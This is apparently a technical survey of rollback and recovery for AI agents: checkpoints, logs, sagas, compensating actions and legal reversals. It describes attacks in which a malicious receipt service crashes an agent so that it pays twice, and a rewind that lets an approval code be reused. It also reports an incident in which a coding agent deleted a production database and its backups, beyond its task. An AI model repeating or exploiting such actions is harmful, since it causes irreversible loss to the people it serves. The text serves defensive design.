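Restoring even a full machine snapshot does not undo changes outside the machine. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that a restored agent may combine information from different times. The restored parts date from the checkpoint, while the outside world and any internal parts that the checkpoint missed are in a later state.

A restored agent may therefore repeat an action that it no longer remembers, such as the $1,200 charge. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and the Claude Code software running an open model, Qwen3-32B. They placed each checkpoint just before a transaction and restored the agent after the transaction had gone through. The agent repeated the transaction in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Because there were few trials and the checkpoints were at the worst possible point, the results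 show how the failure happens but are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

An attacker can provoke the same failure. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500, and the agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software automatically restores it to the checkpoint taken before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again. The model writes a new reference number for the second payment, so the bank does not recognise it as a duplicate.

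Restoring memory can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who obtains a manager's approval for an agent to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval code and tells it to delete another customer's data. If the server checks only that the code is genuine, and not whether it has been used, the second deletion goes through. Both attempts succeeded against such a server, but a server that kept a list of used codes rejected every attempt.

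Some rollback tools save only the agent's own state. *AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's conversation, tool history and settings so that developers can return to a step and try something else. This can save many steps when developers test combinations of options, because combinations share their early steps. If step *i* of an *n*-step task has *xᵢ* options, testing every combination from the beginning takes *n* × *x₁* × … × *xₙ* steps, while testing them with checkpoints takes *x₁* + *x₁x₂* + … + *x₁x₂…xₙ*. The paper's test had one search step followed by three writing steps with two possible prompts each, for which the formulas give 32 steps without checkpoints and 15 with them.

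That test involved finding and summarising research papers, so it had no outside effects to reverse. If a step sent an email, every branch that repeated that step would send another. The released software, *Agent Git* (2025), also advertises "tool reversal" for database writes and calls to other services, which goes beyond restoring the agent's own state.

One remedy is to keep a log of completed actions that survives the restore. When AgentRewind returns to a checkpoint, it reads the results of all earlier steps from its log instead of running them again. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), Crab also gives a restored agent the stored responses to actions it has completed. For actions after the checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare each new request with the log. The second model would return the recorded result for an equivalent request and block one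 that differs in substance, such as a payment to someone else. They have not built this, and the second model could classify a request incorrectly.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a system restores the agent's environment but not its memory. Anthropic's developer toolkit has a function that rewinds files but keeps the conversation. As after a database rollback, the agent may then rely on a change that has been undone. In Claude Code, users can restore the files, the conversation or both.

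Keeping the agent's memory after a rollback is useful because it preserves a record of what has already failed. Planarian keeps the memory for this reason and gives the agent a description of the state it has returned to. *Quine* (2026) calls the goal "rollback without amnesia", which means undoing what an agent did while keeping what it learned.

Zhuang and colleagues compared these choices on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. Each task had a hidden list of requirements, and after a failed submission the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. In the full system, the agent also wrote a note about the failed attempt, and AgentRewind added this note to the restored context.

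| What the system restores | Note about the failed attempt | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files and context | Yes | 87.8% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% |
| Files and context | No | 51.2% |
| Context only | Yes | 43.9% |
| Nothing; the agent carries on | (does not apply) | 62.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rolling back, probably because the agent then worked from an outdated description of the files. Restoring both context and files without a note was also worse than not rolling back, since the agent could repeat the mistake that had led to the rollback.

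In one of the tasks, the outcome depended on the choice of restore point. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately broken test files that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that carried on made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that started again from the beginning got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and passed.

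The size of the gain depends on the tasks. For their own tests, Zhuang and colleagues chose tasks in which ordinary tools destroy information, for example by overwriting the file they read from. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, against 78.7% for continuing without rewinding. Having a second model approve every action in advance cut GPT-5.4's success rate on Zhuang and colleagues' own tasks from 62.2% to 34.1%. The reviewing model was small, so a stronger one might block fewer legitimate actions.

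### Keeping recovery points out of the agent's reach

A recovery point is useless if the agent can delete it along with the data. This happened to PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It took nine seconds to delete the live database and all backups of the storage volume (a virtual disk) that held it, with a single request to the hosting company Railway.

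According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working on a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It used an access token with broad permissions to delete a volume unrelated to its task. When Crane's company asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Rules in a model's instructions make mistakes less likely, but the agent could not have deleted the volume if its token had lacked permission to do so.

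The request that deleted the volume also deleted its backups, so they could not be used to restore the data. They could have helped if the agent had only damaged some of the data.

Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway, quoted by Good Morning America, said that it keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site in case of hardware failure, natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. The agent's request had not reached these backups. Railway has since changed the deletion request so that it takes effect only after a delay, and Tom's Hardware reports that it has extended its 48-hour delay policy.

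A backup is protected from an agent only if none of the agent's credentials can delete it, so storing it on another machine is not enough. An agent inside a virtual machine normally can't change or delete snapshots that the host keeps outside the machine, but it can delete them if it holds a token for the service that manages them.

By this standard, the checkpoints in coding agents are weak protection. Cursor, Tabnine and Qwen Code store them on the user's computer. If the agent can run shell commands with the user's full permissions, one mistaken delete command can remove both the project and its checkpoints. AgentRewind keeps its hidden repository outside the working folder, which protects it from an agent that wipes the folder but not from one that can write anywhere on the machine.

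An agent can also delete parts of a project's own Git history. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and also rescue coworkers' work that survives only in versions no longer attached to any branch. Removing the passwords involves purging all such versions, so if the agent does this before the rescue, that work is permanently lost.

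*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, keeps its history in an append-only log. Rewinding an agent adds a marker to the log and restores the affected files from a separate record of changes. The abandoned steps stay in the log, so a mistaken rewind does not destroy the evidence of what happened.

For the renewal, a separate backup account could copy the configuration folder every hour to storage that the agent's account cannot write to. The backup account would fetch the files itself, so the agent would never need a password for the storage. A delay on deletions also protects against an administrator's mistake, but only if someone notices it before the delay runs out.

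## Why effects outside the system cannot be rolled back

With the right preparation, the company in the renewal example can restore its configuration file and its database row exactly. It has no equivalent way to take back the $1,200 charge or the emailed receipt. The reason is a short argument:

1. A rollback mechanism can restore only state that it controls.
2. An external effect changes state that someone else controls.
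3. That party, or anyone else who learns of the change, may act on it before the reversal.

The company's logs and snapshots therefore cannot guarantee a return to the earlier situation. Banks, airlines and mail systems do reverse external effects every day, but the company depends on their cooperation and on nobody having acted in the meantime.

### Testing the premises

According to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system controls state only if it alone can modify that state and it can restore the earlier version. Unlike the card charge, a database meets both conditions because, according to *AtomicFaaS* (2026), it owns all the data that a transaction touches.

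An online document with a version history is only an apparent exception to the first premise. A user can return it to yesterday's version with one click, but the provider holds the document, carries out the restoration and decides how long to keep old versions. As long as the provider offers version history and nobody else is editing the document, the company can reasonably treat it as inside the system boundary. The boundary therefore depends on access rights and contracts, and a change in the provider's terms can move it.

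When an employee emails a colleague and both mailboxes are on the company's own server, an administrator can delete the message from each. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies every sent email as irreversible, but its own test is whether the software can restore the earlier state by itself. By that test, an unread internal email could count as reversible. Reversibility depends on who controls the mailbox and on whether the colleague has read the message, since deleting it does not erase their memory of it.

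The hardest case for the third premise is a recalled email that nobody has read. If the mail system removes the message before any person or program opens it, the recall is as good as a rollback. The premise still holds because it requires only that someone *may* act first. The sender also has trouble confirming that nobody did, because an "unread" mark does not rule out a preview on a locked phone, an automatic forwarding rule, or another company's agent that has already summarised the message.

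Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general protection against such reactions is to control who can see an effect before it is final. This is impossible in some tasks. For example, an agent negotiating a price has to make an offer to learn how the other side will respond.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured what happens when a system sends messages immediately and tries to repair the effects if the task fails. They ran tasks that sent real messages to a test receiver and made the tasks abort for five reasons, with 100 trials of each. Under a system that relied on compensation, messages from aborted tasks reached the receiver for four of the five reasons. Under one that restarted from checkpoints, this happened for two, tool failures and timeouts, because the retried calls sent the messages again. Systems that held messages until commit let none out. The results show that these leaks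 come from sending messages before the task commits rather than from careless programming. They don't show how often such leaks happen in practice, because the researchers chose the reasons for aborting.

Newer recovery software still has this limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recent systems, including one that uses machine-checked proofs to decide whether restoring an agent is safe. All of them still depend on how the outside provider handles effects that have already left the system.

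### Gray's real actions

The distinction goes back to early work on database transactions. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted actions into three groups. A program need not undo an "unprotected" action, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo a "protected" action, such as updating a database record, if the transaction aborts. It cannot undo a "real" action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings.

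Gray illustrated the idea with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string as he entered the Labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string served as a log that let Theseus reverse his route, but not the killing.

Keeping every past version of the data does not make outside effects reversible. Gray examined proposals for databases that store a new dated version of an object instead of overwriting it. Such a database can show the accounts as they stood at the end of any year, but Gray could not see how to represent a write to a physical device, such as a reactor's control rods, as another version. Similarly, selecting an older version of a cash machine's record does not return the banknotes it has paid out.

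Jim Gray's rule was to defer real actions until the transaction commits. After that, only a further transaction can correct a mistake. He compared this to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an entry but add a correcting one. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview in Dr. Dobb's, he gave the example of handing someone a dollar bill. The giver can ask for it back, but that is another action, and the recipient can refuse.

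Nobody can undo a hole drilled in metal, but someone who has been handed a dollar could easily return it. Most external effects of software agents are like handing over the dollar, in that reversing them requires the other party's cooperation. Gray illustrated this with a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a customer. Each booking is a completed transaction with another organisation, so the travel agent cannot abort it alone and has to request a cancellation.

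### The output commit problem

Researchers who study crash recovery found the same limit in programs made up of several processes that exchange messages, save checkpoints, and return to them after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains why one process often cannot roll back by itself. If process A sends a message to process B and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, B has received a message that A, in its restored state, has not yet sent. The recovery system fixes this contradiction by rolling B back too.

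That remedy fails when the receiver is a printer or a cash machine. The survey represents the outside world as a special process that never crashes, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. Before the system sends anything to this process, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, despite any later failure. This requirement is called the output commit problem.

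In the renewal, the problem could arise like this:

1. The company's software saves a checkpoint of the agent.
2. The model chooses the yearly plan and requests a charge of $1,200.
3. The software sends the request, and the provider charges the card.
4. The machine crashes before the software has saved the model's choice.
5. The software restores the checkpoint and asks the model again. This time the model chooses a monthly plan, and the agent records a monthly subscription.

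The customer has now paid for a year, but the company's database shows a month. To prevent this, before the software sends the charge in step 3, it must save the model's reply to storage that survives a crash. After a restart, it reads the saved reply instead of calling the model again. It must also save messages that arrive from outside, such as the customer's original request, because they may not be sent again.

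Saving recovery information before sending output causes delay. In pessimistic logging, a process saves each unpredictable event before anyone outside can see its effects. The process can then send output without consulting the others, but it has to pause for every save. In coordinated checkpointing, the processes save a joint checkpoint before any output is sent, which slows each output. If processes save checkpoints independently and keep no log, the survey lists output commit as impossible.

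Replaying from a log works only if the log records everything unpredictable, including each of the model's replies. Zheng and colleagues identify the repeated payments made by restored agents as a case of the output commit problem.

Solving the output commit problem ensures that the system has a record of what it sent, but not that the output was correct. If the agent charges a customer who has cancelled, even a perfect log only records the mistaken charge, and the company still needs the provider's help to return the money.

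### Email and chat

Sending an email places a copy on the recipient's mail server, and the standard protocol for delivering mail has no command to take it back. Microsoft Outlook can recall a message only when the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation, where one mail system controls both mailboxes. Gmail's "Undo Send" button works for any recipient, but only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending.

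When a sender deletes a message, a chat service can remove it for everyone because all participants read it from the service's servers. Screenshots, notification emails and copies that other programs have exported remain, because the service does not control where they are stored.

After the recall window closes, the sender can only send another message. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a follow-up cancellation notice as compensation for a mistaken notification. A quick correction may be enough for the renewal receipt, but it would help less if the customer had already forwarded the receipt to an employer and claimed the expense.

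### Card charges and bank transfers

The payment network's rules and the law determine what reversing a payment means, and they differ widely between payment methods. The table shows how reversal works for each method after a payment has gone through.

| Payment method | Available reversal | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US credit card, disputed by the customer | The card issuer investigates and removes the charge if it finds a billing error | The customer must write within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge |
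| US bank payment through the ACH network | The originator can send a reversing entry for a duplicate or for a wrong party, amount or date | 5 banking days after settlement |
| Euro direct debit under the SEPA core scheme | The customer's bank refunds the payment without asking for a reason | 8 weeks after the debit |
| US transfer through Fedwire or FedNow | The sender can ask for the money back, and the recipient's bank can decline | None as of right, because settlement is final |

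The company can also refund the card charge, the simplest remedy in the renewal. But a refund may take days to arrive, and Waghmare and Sufi observe that compensable actions in general can still do harm in the meantime. If the agent charged a debit card, the missing $1,200 might cause the customer's rent payment to fail, and a refund the following week would not remove the landlord's late fee.

The ACH rule covers errors in the payment instruction but not in the decision behind it. If the company had collected the $1,200 from the customer's bank account through ACH, the agent would have debited the customer it meant to, for the intended amount and on the intended day. The earlier cancellation would therefore probably not justify a reversing entry, and the company would have to return the money in a new payment.

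Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the US law for business wire transfers, a sender can cancel a payment order if the bank receives the cancellation in time to act before it accepts the order. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, cancellation generally needs that bank's agreement. Even then, the article allows it only for unauthorised payments and certain mistakes, such as duplicates and overpayments. This finality lets a seller safely ship goods after receiving payment. A cryptocurrency transfer has no bank in the middle, so the sender can only ask the recipient to return the funds.

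Rules written for fraud fit an agent's mistakes poorly. Regulation E, the US rule on consumer bank transfers, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers. But it does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. It is unclear how this exclusion applies when a customer gives their login to a software agent, so the bank may not treat the agent's wrong payment like a theft.

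### Publication and disclosure

When an agent publishes something, deleting the original does not delete the copies. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data someone has already copied. The paper recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as its commands. By that standard, reporting "file restored" would be misleading if the file had gone out to a thousand customers before it was restored.

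Software registries restrict withdrawals because other people may have already built on a package. For example, npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, lets an author withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. Even a permitted withdrawal does not remove the package from computers that have already downloaded it.

Disclosing a secret is harder to repair because the harm lies in what someone now knows. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain an API key, which works like a password for a service. It then drafts a message summarising the logs for the on-call team's channel. If the message contains the key and is sent, the company can delete the message but has to assume that someone has copied the key.

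The company can make the disclosed key useless by cancelling it and issuing a new one, but it cannot recall any data that someone has already downloaded with the old key. This remedy also works only for secrets that can be replaced, such as a key or a card number, and not for information such as a patient's medical history.

### Services with no inverse and physical actions

Some services offer an action but no way to reverse it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the ticket is non-refundable, so the customer has lost €900 even though every tool worked correctly.

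*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rollback as one way to interrupt an agent, but rollback needs an inverse for every external operation, and some operations have none. An agent's software often can't tell in advance which operations lack an inverse. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the Model Context Protocol's standard tool labels have no field for whether a compensating action exists.

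Calling a tool with the opposite name does not necessarily undo an action. If an agent deletes a customer's support ticket on an outside service and then replaces it using the "create ticket" tool, the new ticket usually has a new number and a new creation date. Links to the old ticket no longer work, and the service may notify everyone involved again. Having a local copy of the text reduces the loss but does not restore the original ticket.

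Reversing a physical action can restore a device's setting without undoing the effects. An agent can close a valve it opened by mistake, but the water has already flowed out. It can relock a door it unlocked, but someone may already have come in. A sensor showing that the valve or lock is back in its original position is therefore poor evidence that the effects were undone.

### Reversibility can expire

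Many of these reversals are possible only within a limited window. Let *w* be the length of that window, *d* the time until someone notices the mistake, and *r* the time it takes to get a reversal accepted. The reversal works only if *d* + *r* ≤ *w*. In the renewal, *d* is one hour, which is too late for Gmail's 30-second window but early in a 60-day period for disputing a card charge. If the company reviewed its agent's work only once a week, it would also miss npm's 72-hour window in most cases.

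The rules for cancelling an airline booking can change with both time and events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces a policy under which an airline's customer-service agent may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, the agent may still cancel a business-class ticket, but it may cancel an economy ticket only if the airline has cancelled the flight or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. Once the passenger has flown any part of the trip, the agent can't cancel at all and must transfer the case.

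The airline's cancellation tool does not check these rules, so the agent must check them before each call. A request that is allowed 23 hours after booking can break the rules two hours later, so a fixed label such as "cancellable" on the booking tool would be wrong some of the time. A more useful record would include the deadline and the events that end the right to cancel, such as the first flight.

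The same applies to rollback previews shown to users. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback dialog that shows which completed steps the system would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. The preview stays accurate only if the software checks the deadlines again when the user opens it.

### Legal remedies

Gray counted "legal redress" among the ways to correct a bad transaction. Like a technical correction, legal redress is a further action that leaves the first one in the record. US law is by default unfavourable to a company whose agent makes a mistake, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

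Section 10 of the act contains a rule for errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the result if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also:

- promptly notify the other party of the error on learning of it;
- take reasonable steps to return or destroy whatever they received, as the other party instructs;
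- not have used it or gained any benefit from it.

A customer who types 100 instead of 10 into an automated shop could use this rule, unless the shop displayed the order and asked for confirmation. The rule does not help a company whose own agent made the error, such as the company in the renewal. Its drafters also had human slips in mind, so if a customer's shopping agent orders 100 items by itself, it is debatable whether the customer made the error. When the rule does not apply, the act leaves the matter to the contract and the general law of mistake.

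The law can forbid a reversal that is technically possible. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two parties' programs had made on a cryptocurrency exchange after a fault, at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had full technical control of its ledger and reversed the trades the next day, but the court held that this was a breach of contract. Because a program cannot know that a price is a mistake, the majority considered what the person who wrote the program that profited had known, and found no knowledge of such a mistake. For agents, control in the first premise therefore has to include legal authority as well as write access.

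Even a successful claim can take years. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent almost $900 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, when it meant to pay only interest. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A court ruled in their favour in 2021, and Citibank won on appeal only in September 2022. A customer is unlikely to sue over $1,200, and a company that mistakenly pays out $1,200 has little reason to spend more than that on lawyers to get it back.

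## Compensating actions and sagas

A refund or a cancellation can compensate for a single payment or booking. When a task has several such steps and a later one fails, the software has to know which compensations to run and in what order. Database researchers solved a version of this problem in the 1980s with sagas, which several recovery systems for agents now build on.

### The 1987 definition

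In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to stop long database transactions from blocking short ones. A long transaction is also more likely to cause a deadlock, where transactions wait for each other and none can continue. The paper cites an analysis in which deadlocks grow with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction uses.

A saga splits the long transaction into steps *T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits as soon as it finishes. Every step except the last has a compensating transaction, which gives *C₁*, *C₂*, …, *Cₙ₋₁*. The database guarantees one of two outcomes:

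- *T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*: every step commits.
- *T₁*, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C₁*, for some *j* < *n*: the first *j* steps commit, and their compensations then run in reverse order.

The renewal fits this pattern:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *T₁* | Edit the configuration file | *C₁*: write the old setting back |
| *T₂* | Update the customer's row | *C₂*: move the paid-until date back a year |
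| *T₃* | Charge $1,200 | *C₃*: refund $1,200 |
| *T₄* | Email the receipt | None |

If the bank declines the card, *T₃* has no effect, and the software runs *C₂* and then *C₁*. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover a case where an employee discovers an hour later that the customer had cancelled. The company can still run *C₃*, *C₂* and *C₁*, but it also needs a *C₄*, such as an email withdrawing the receipt. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to language models and gives the last step a compensation too. This suits agents because a mistake may not be discovered until the finished task is checked.

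### Backward and forward recovery

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the software instead retries the failed step or finds another way to do it, then continues to the end of the saga.

Many sagas contain a pivot, a point after which they can only go forward. Every step completed before the pivot must have a workable compensation, and every step after it must be one that the software can repeat until it succeeds.

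In the renewal, the charge is a natural pivot. Before it, the company can easily restore the file and the row. After it, only the receipt is left, and refunding a valid payment because the mail server is down would make little sense. The software should keep retrying the receipt, with an idempotency key or similar protection against sending it twice. If the customer's address no longer exists, retrying won't help and a person has to take over.

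The order of the steps determines where the pivot falls. If the agent emailed the receipt before charging the card, the receipt would become the pivot, because the company cannot unsend it. If the card were then declined, the saga could be neither completed nor fully undone. A safer order puts the compensable steps before the pivot and only repeatable steps after it.

### The cost of a successful refund

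Suppose the payment provider charges the company a fee of 2.9% plus $0.30 and keeps it when the company refunds the customer. The fee on the renewal is:

0.029 × $1,200 + $0.30 = $34.80 + $0.30 = $35.10

The company received $1,164.90 and pays back $1,200, so it loses $35.10 even though the compensation succeeded. If the agent makes the same mistake with 100 customers, the company loses $3,510.

The residue also grows each time an agent undoes an action and then repeats it. An agent that charges a card, refunds it and charges it again incurs an unnecessary fee, even though the final balance is right. Other things being equal, a recovery system that runs fewer compensations is therefore better.

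### What sagas give up

A saga is not isolated, because other programs can see the result of each step as soon as it commits. Garcia-Molina and Salem state that the database does not try to notify or abort transactions that read a result before it was compensated. In the renewal, a marketing program that reads the customer's row between *T₂* and *C₂* might send a loyalty discount, which *C₂* does not withdraw.

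A saga also does not guarantee that undoing a step returns the database to its earlier state. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations. A saga step adds one, making 101, and another customer's booking then makes it 102. Writing 100 back would erase the other customer's booking. The compensation should instead subtract one, which cancels the saga's reservation and leaves 101.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that compensations work. That is reasonable inside one database, which can repeat a failed compensation after a crash. It is less reasonable for an agent that depends on outside services. If a rollback needs ten compensations, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is:

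0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Almost one rollback in ten would leave at least one action uncompensated. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require each compensation to succeed 99.9% of the time.

Real compensations are rarely independent. If all ten go through one provider that is available 99% of the time, they mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance of a complete rollback is closer to 99%. But when they fail, retrying immediately is of little use because the provider is still down. Compensations also tend to run just after something has gone wrong, so they may fail more often than the same operations normally would.

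There is little evidence on how agents handle failed compensations. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, lists five points at which a fault can occur, including during compensation. Its experiments cover three of these points, but not compensation.

### Asking a model for the compensation

In a traditional saga, a programmer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the software needs either a compensation for every tool or a way to find one when needed.

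GoEX, the 2024 system by Patil and colleagues, keeps a table that pairs actions with the calls that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, GoEX has a language model generate the reverse call and later records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe their philosophy as letting the model be wrong at most once. A single error may be acceptable for a chat message, but less so for a $1,200 charge. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

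Matching two tool names is not always enough to undo an action. Patil and colleagues point out that a function for deleting Slack messages may also need to know how many to delete. A generated undo could call the right function and still delete too many messages.

For databases and files, GoEX can test a generated undo before relying on it. For files, it copies the folder into an isolated container, runs the action and the undo on the copy, and compares the contents. Copying a large database would take a lot of time and storage, so the model writes a miniature one for the test. But the model also writes the undo and the test, so the same mistake can affect all three. If the miniature database lacks a column, for instance, the test could miss damage to that column in the real one. The paper does not measure how often the generated undo actions are correct.

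To limit actions that cannot be undone, GoEX by default searches the user's request for a service's name and supplies only that service's credentials. This filter is too crude for a request such as "Renew Ana's subscription", which names neither the payment provider nor the mail service, so the developer would have to supply a better rule.

SagaLLM gives the model a larger role. A person first approves a plan, such as a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system then works without a person:

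1. A model turns the plan into a workflow of steps and dependencies.
2. For each step and each connection between steps, it generates an agent to do the work and another agent to compensate for it.
3. The system checks the workflow, including the compensations, and revises it until it passes.
4. As the steps run, a separate validation agent checks their inputs and outputs, and a coordinator records how to compensate for each step.
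5. If a check fails, the coordinator uses the dependencies to find the affected steps, runs their compensations in reverse order and replans that part of the trip.

If the flight to Berlin fails its check, for example, SagaLLM cancels the reservation, requests a refund, returns the money to the trip's budget and reconsiders the hotel and train. Returning the full amount to the budget is correct only if the airline refunds the full fare. If the airline keeps $200, the new plan will rely on $200 that the traveller no longer has. The flight agent records the airline's cancellation policy, so the system has the information to avoid this error.

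According to its companion paper, *ALAS* (2025), the system generates a compensation agent by identifying the operations that change state, then choosing a strategy such as undoing, retrying or asking for help. According to the paper, this guarantees that every such operation has a defined reversal. The reversal may still fail, for example if a ticket is non-refundable.

Chang and Geng's experiments test planning more than compensation. They gave four models two scheduling problems, a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, each in two versions. In one wedding version, a traffic accident at 1:00 PM forces a change of plan. DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although under the original plan the driver would already have been there since 12:40. SagaLLM's permanent record of completed actions is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The problems involved schedules, not real bookings,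 so no outside service could refuse a cancellation or keep a fee. The paper leaves formal verification of the generated compensation code to future work.

### Compensating from a log

A plan made in advance is of limited use when something unexpected happens. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) instead describes software that compensates only for what the agent has done. RAC intercepts the agent's tool calls, so developers can add it to existing agents without rewriting them.

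Before each call runs, RAC writes it to a permanent log as pending. When the call returns, RAC marks it as completed or failed and stores any result. If a call fails, RAC tries three remedies in turn:

1. It repeats the call, with pauses between attempts, unless the error looks permanent.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. It rolls back the whole task. It reconstructs the order of the steps from the log, finds a compensation for each, takes the necessary inputs from the recorded results, and runs the compensations from last to first.

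For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, RAC finds the flight's confirmation number in the log and passes it to the cancellation tool. It then adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context.

A log of changes is not enough for recovery without compensations to run. Sah and colleagues tested a stripped-down recovery method that logged changes but had no compensations and could not query the outside service. It recovered 43.9% of the faulted tasks that the agents could otherwise complete, compared with 42.8% for simply retrying. The test used small open models and only one kind of fault, a lost confirmation.

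RAC assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and stopping at each one would disrupt normal work. The rule is risky for the emailed receipt in the renewal. If RAC finds no tool for unsending email, it treats the email as harmless, and its report may give the impression that the rollback was complete. It would be safer to let developers mark tools whose effects cannot be compensated for.

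RAC can also leave a rollback incomplete. In its published pseudocode, the first failed compensation ends the loop and produces an error report. If the renewal's refund failed, RAC would stop without restoring the row and the file, even though the company controls both. Running the remaining compensations would leave less to repair by hand, at least where they do not depend on the failed one.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and a standard agent, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On customer-service tasks, an agent succeeded if it either completed the request or properly handed it to a person. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of cases but completed the request in only 2%, while RAC succeeded in 99%, by completing the request every time. An agent that hands everything over takes few actions that might need compensation, so completion rates matter when comparing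 recovery systems.

The researchers also added three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. Each system had three attempts:

| What goes wrong | Standard agent | Standard agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Factory machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

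The flight problem is the best test of a saga, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. The results list 15 compensations for RAC on this problem, although each run needed only two. The extra compensations probably occurred because the agent started booking again after a rollback. With GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini, no system solved this problem in three attempts.

SagaLLM tended to compensate far more. On the Thanksgiving problem, Perera and colleagues recorded 137 compensations. If each had refunded the $1,200 charge, the fees would have totaled $4,808.70. When they removed the limits on the problem with permanent machine failures, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

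These comparisons have limitations. SagaLLM's published code did not run, so Perera and colleagues repaired it, and the original version might have behaved differently. With only three attempts per problem, one lucky run changes a result considerably. The paper also reports inconsistent results for RAC with Gemini on the Thanksgiving problem, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

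### Undoing repairs that make things worse

Undo can also let an agent try several solutions. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. If the repair makes matters worse, an undo agent reverses it, and the system tries something else.

STRATUS measures how bad a state *s* is with a severity score:

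μ(*s*) = *w₁*|*A*| + *w₂*|*V*| + *w₃*|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Before a repair, the system records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not increased, the repair commits. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

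Suppose the severity is 15 and the agent installs a faulty version of a program, raising the severity to 30. STRATUS undoes the change, which returns the severity to 15. A good upgrade might raise the severity from 15 to 22 while the program restarts and then lower it to 11, so STRATUS commits the upgrade. Each repair is committed only if the severity ends up the same or lower, and is otherwise undone, so the severity between repairs never rises above its initial value.

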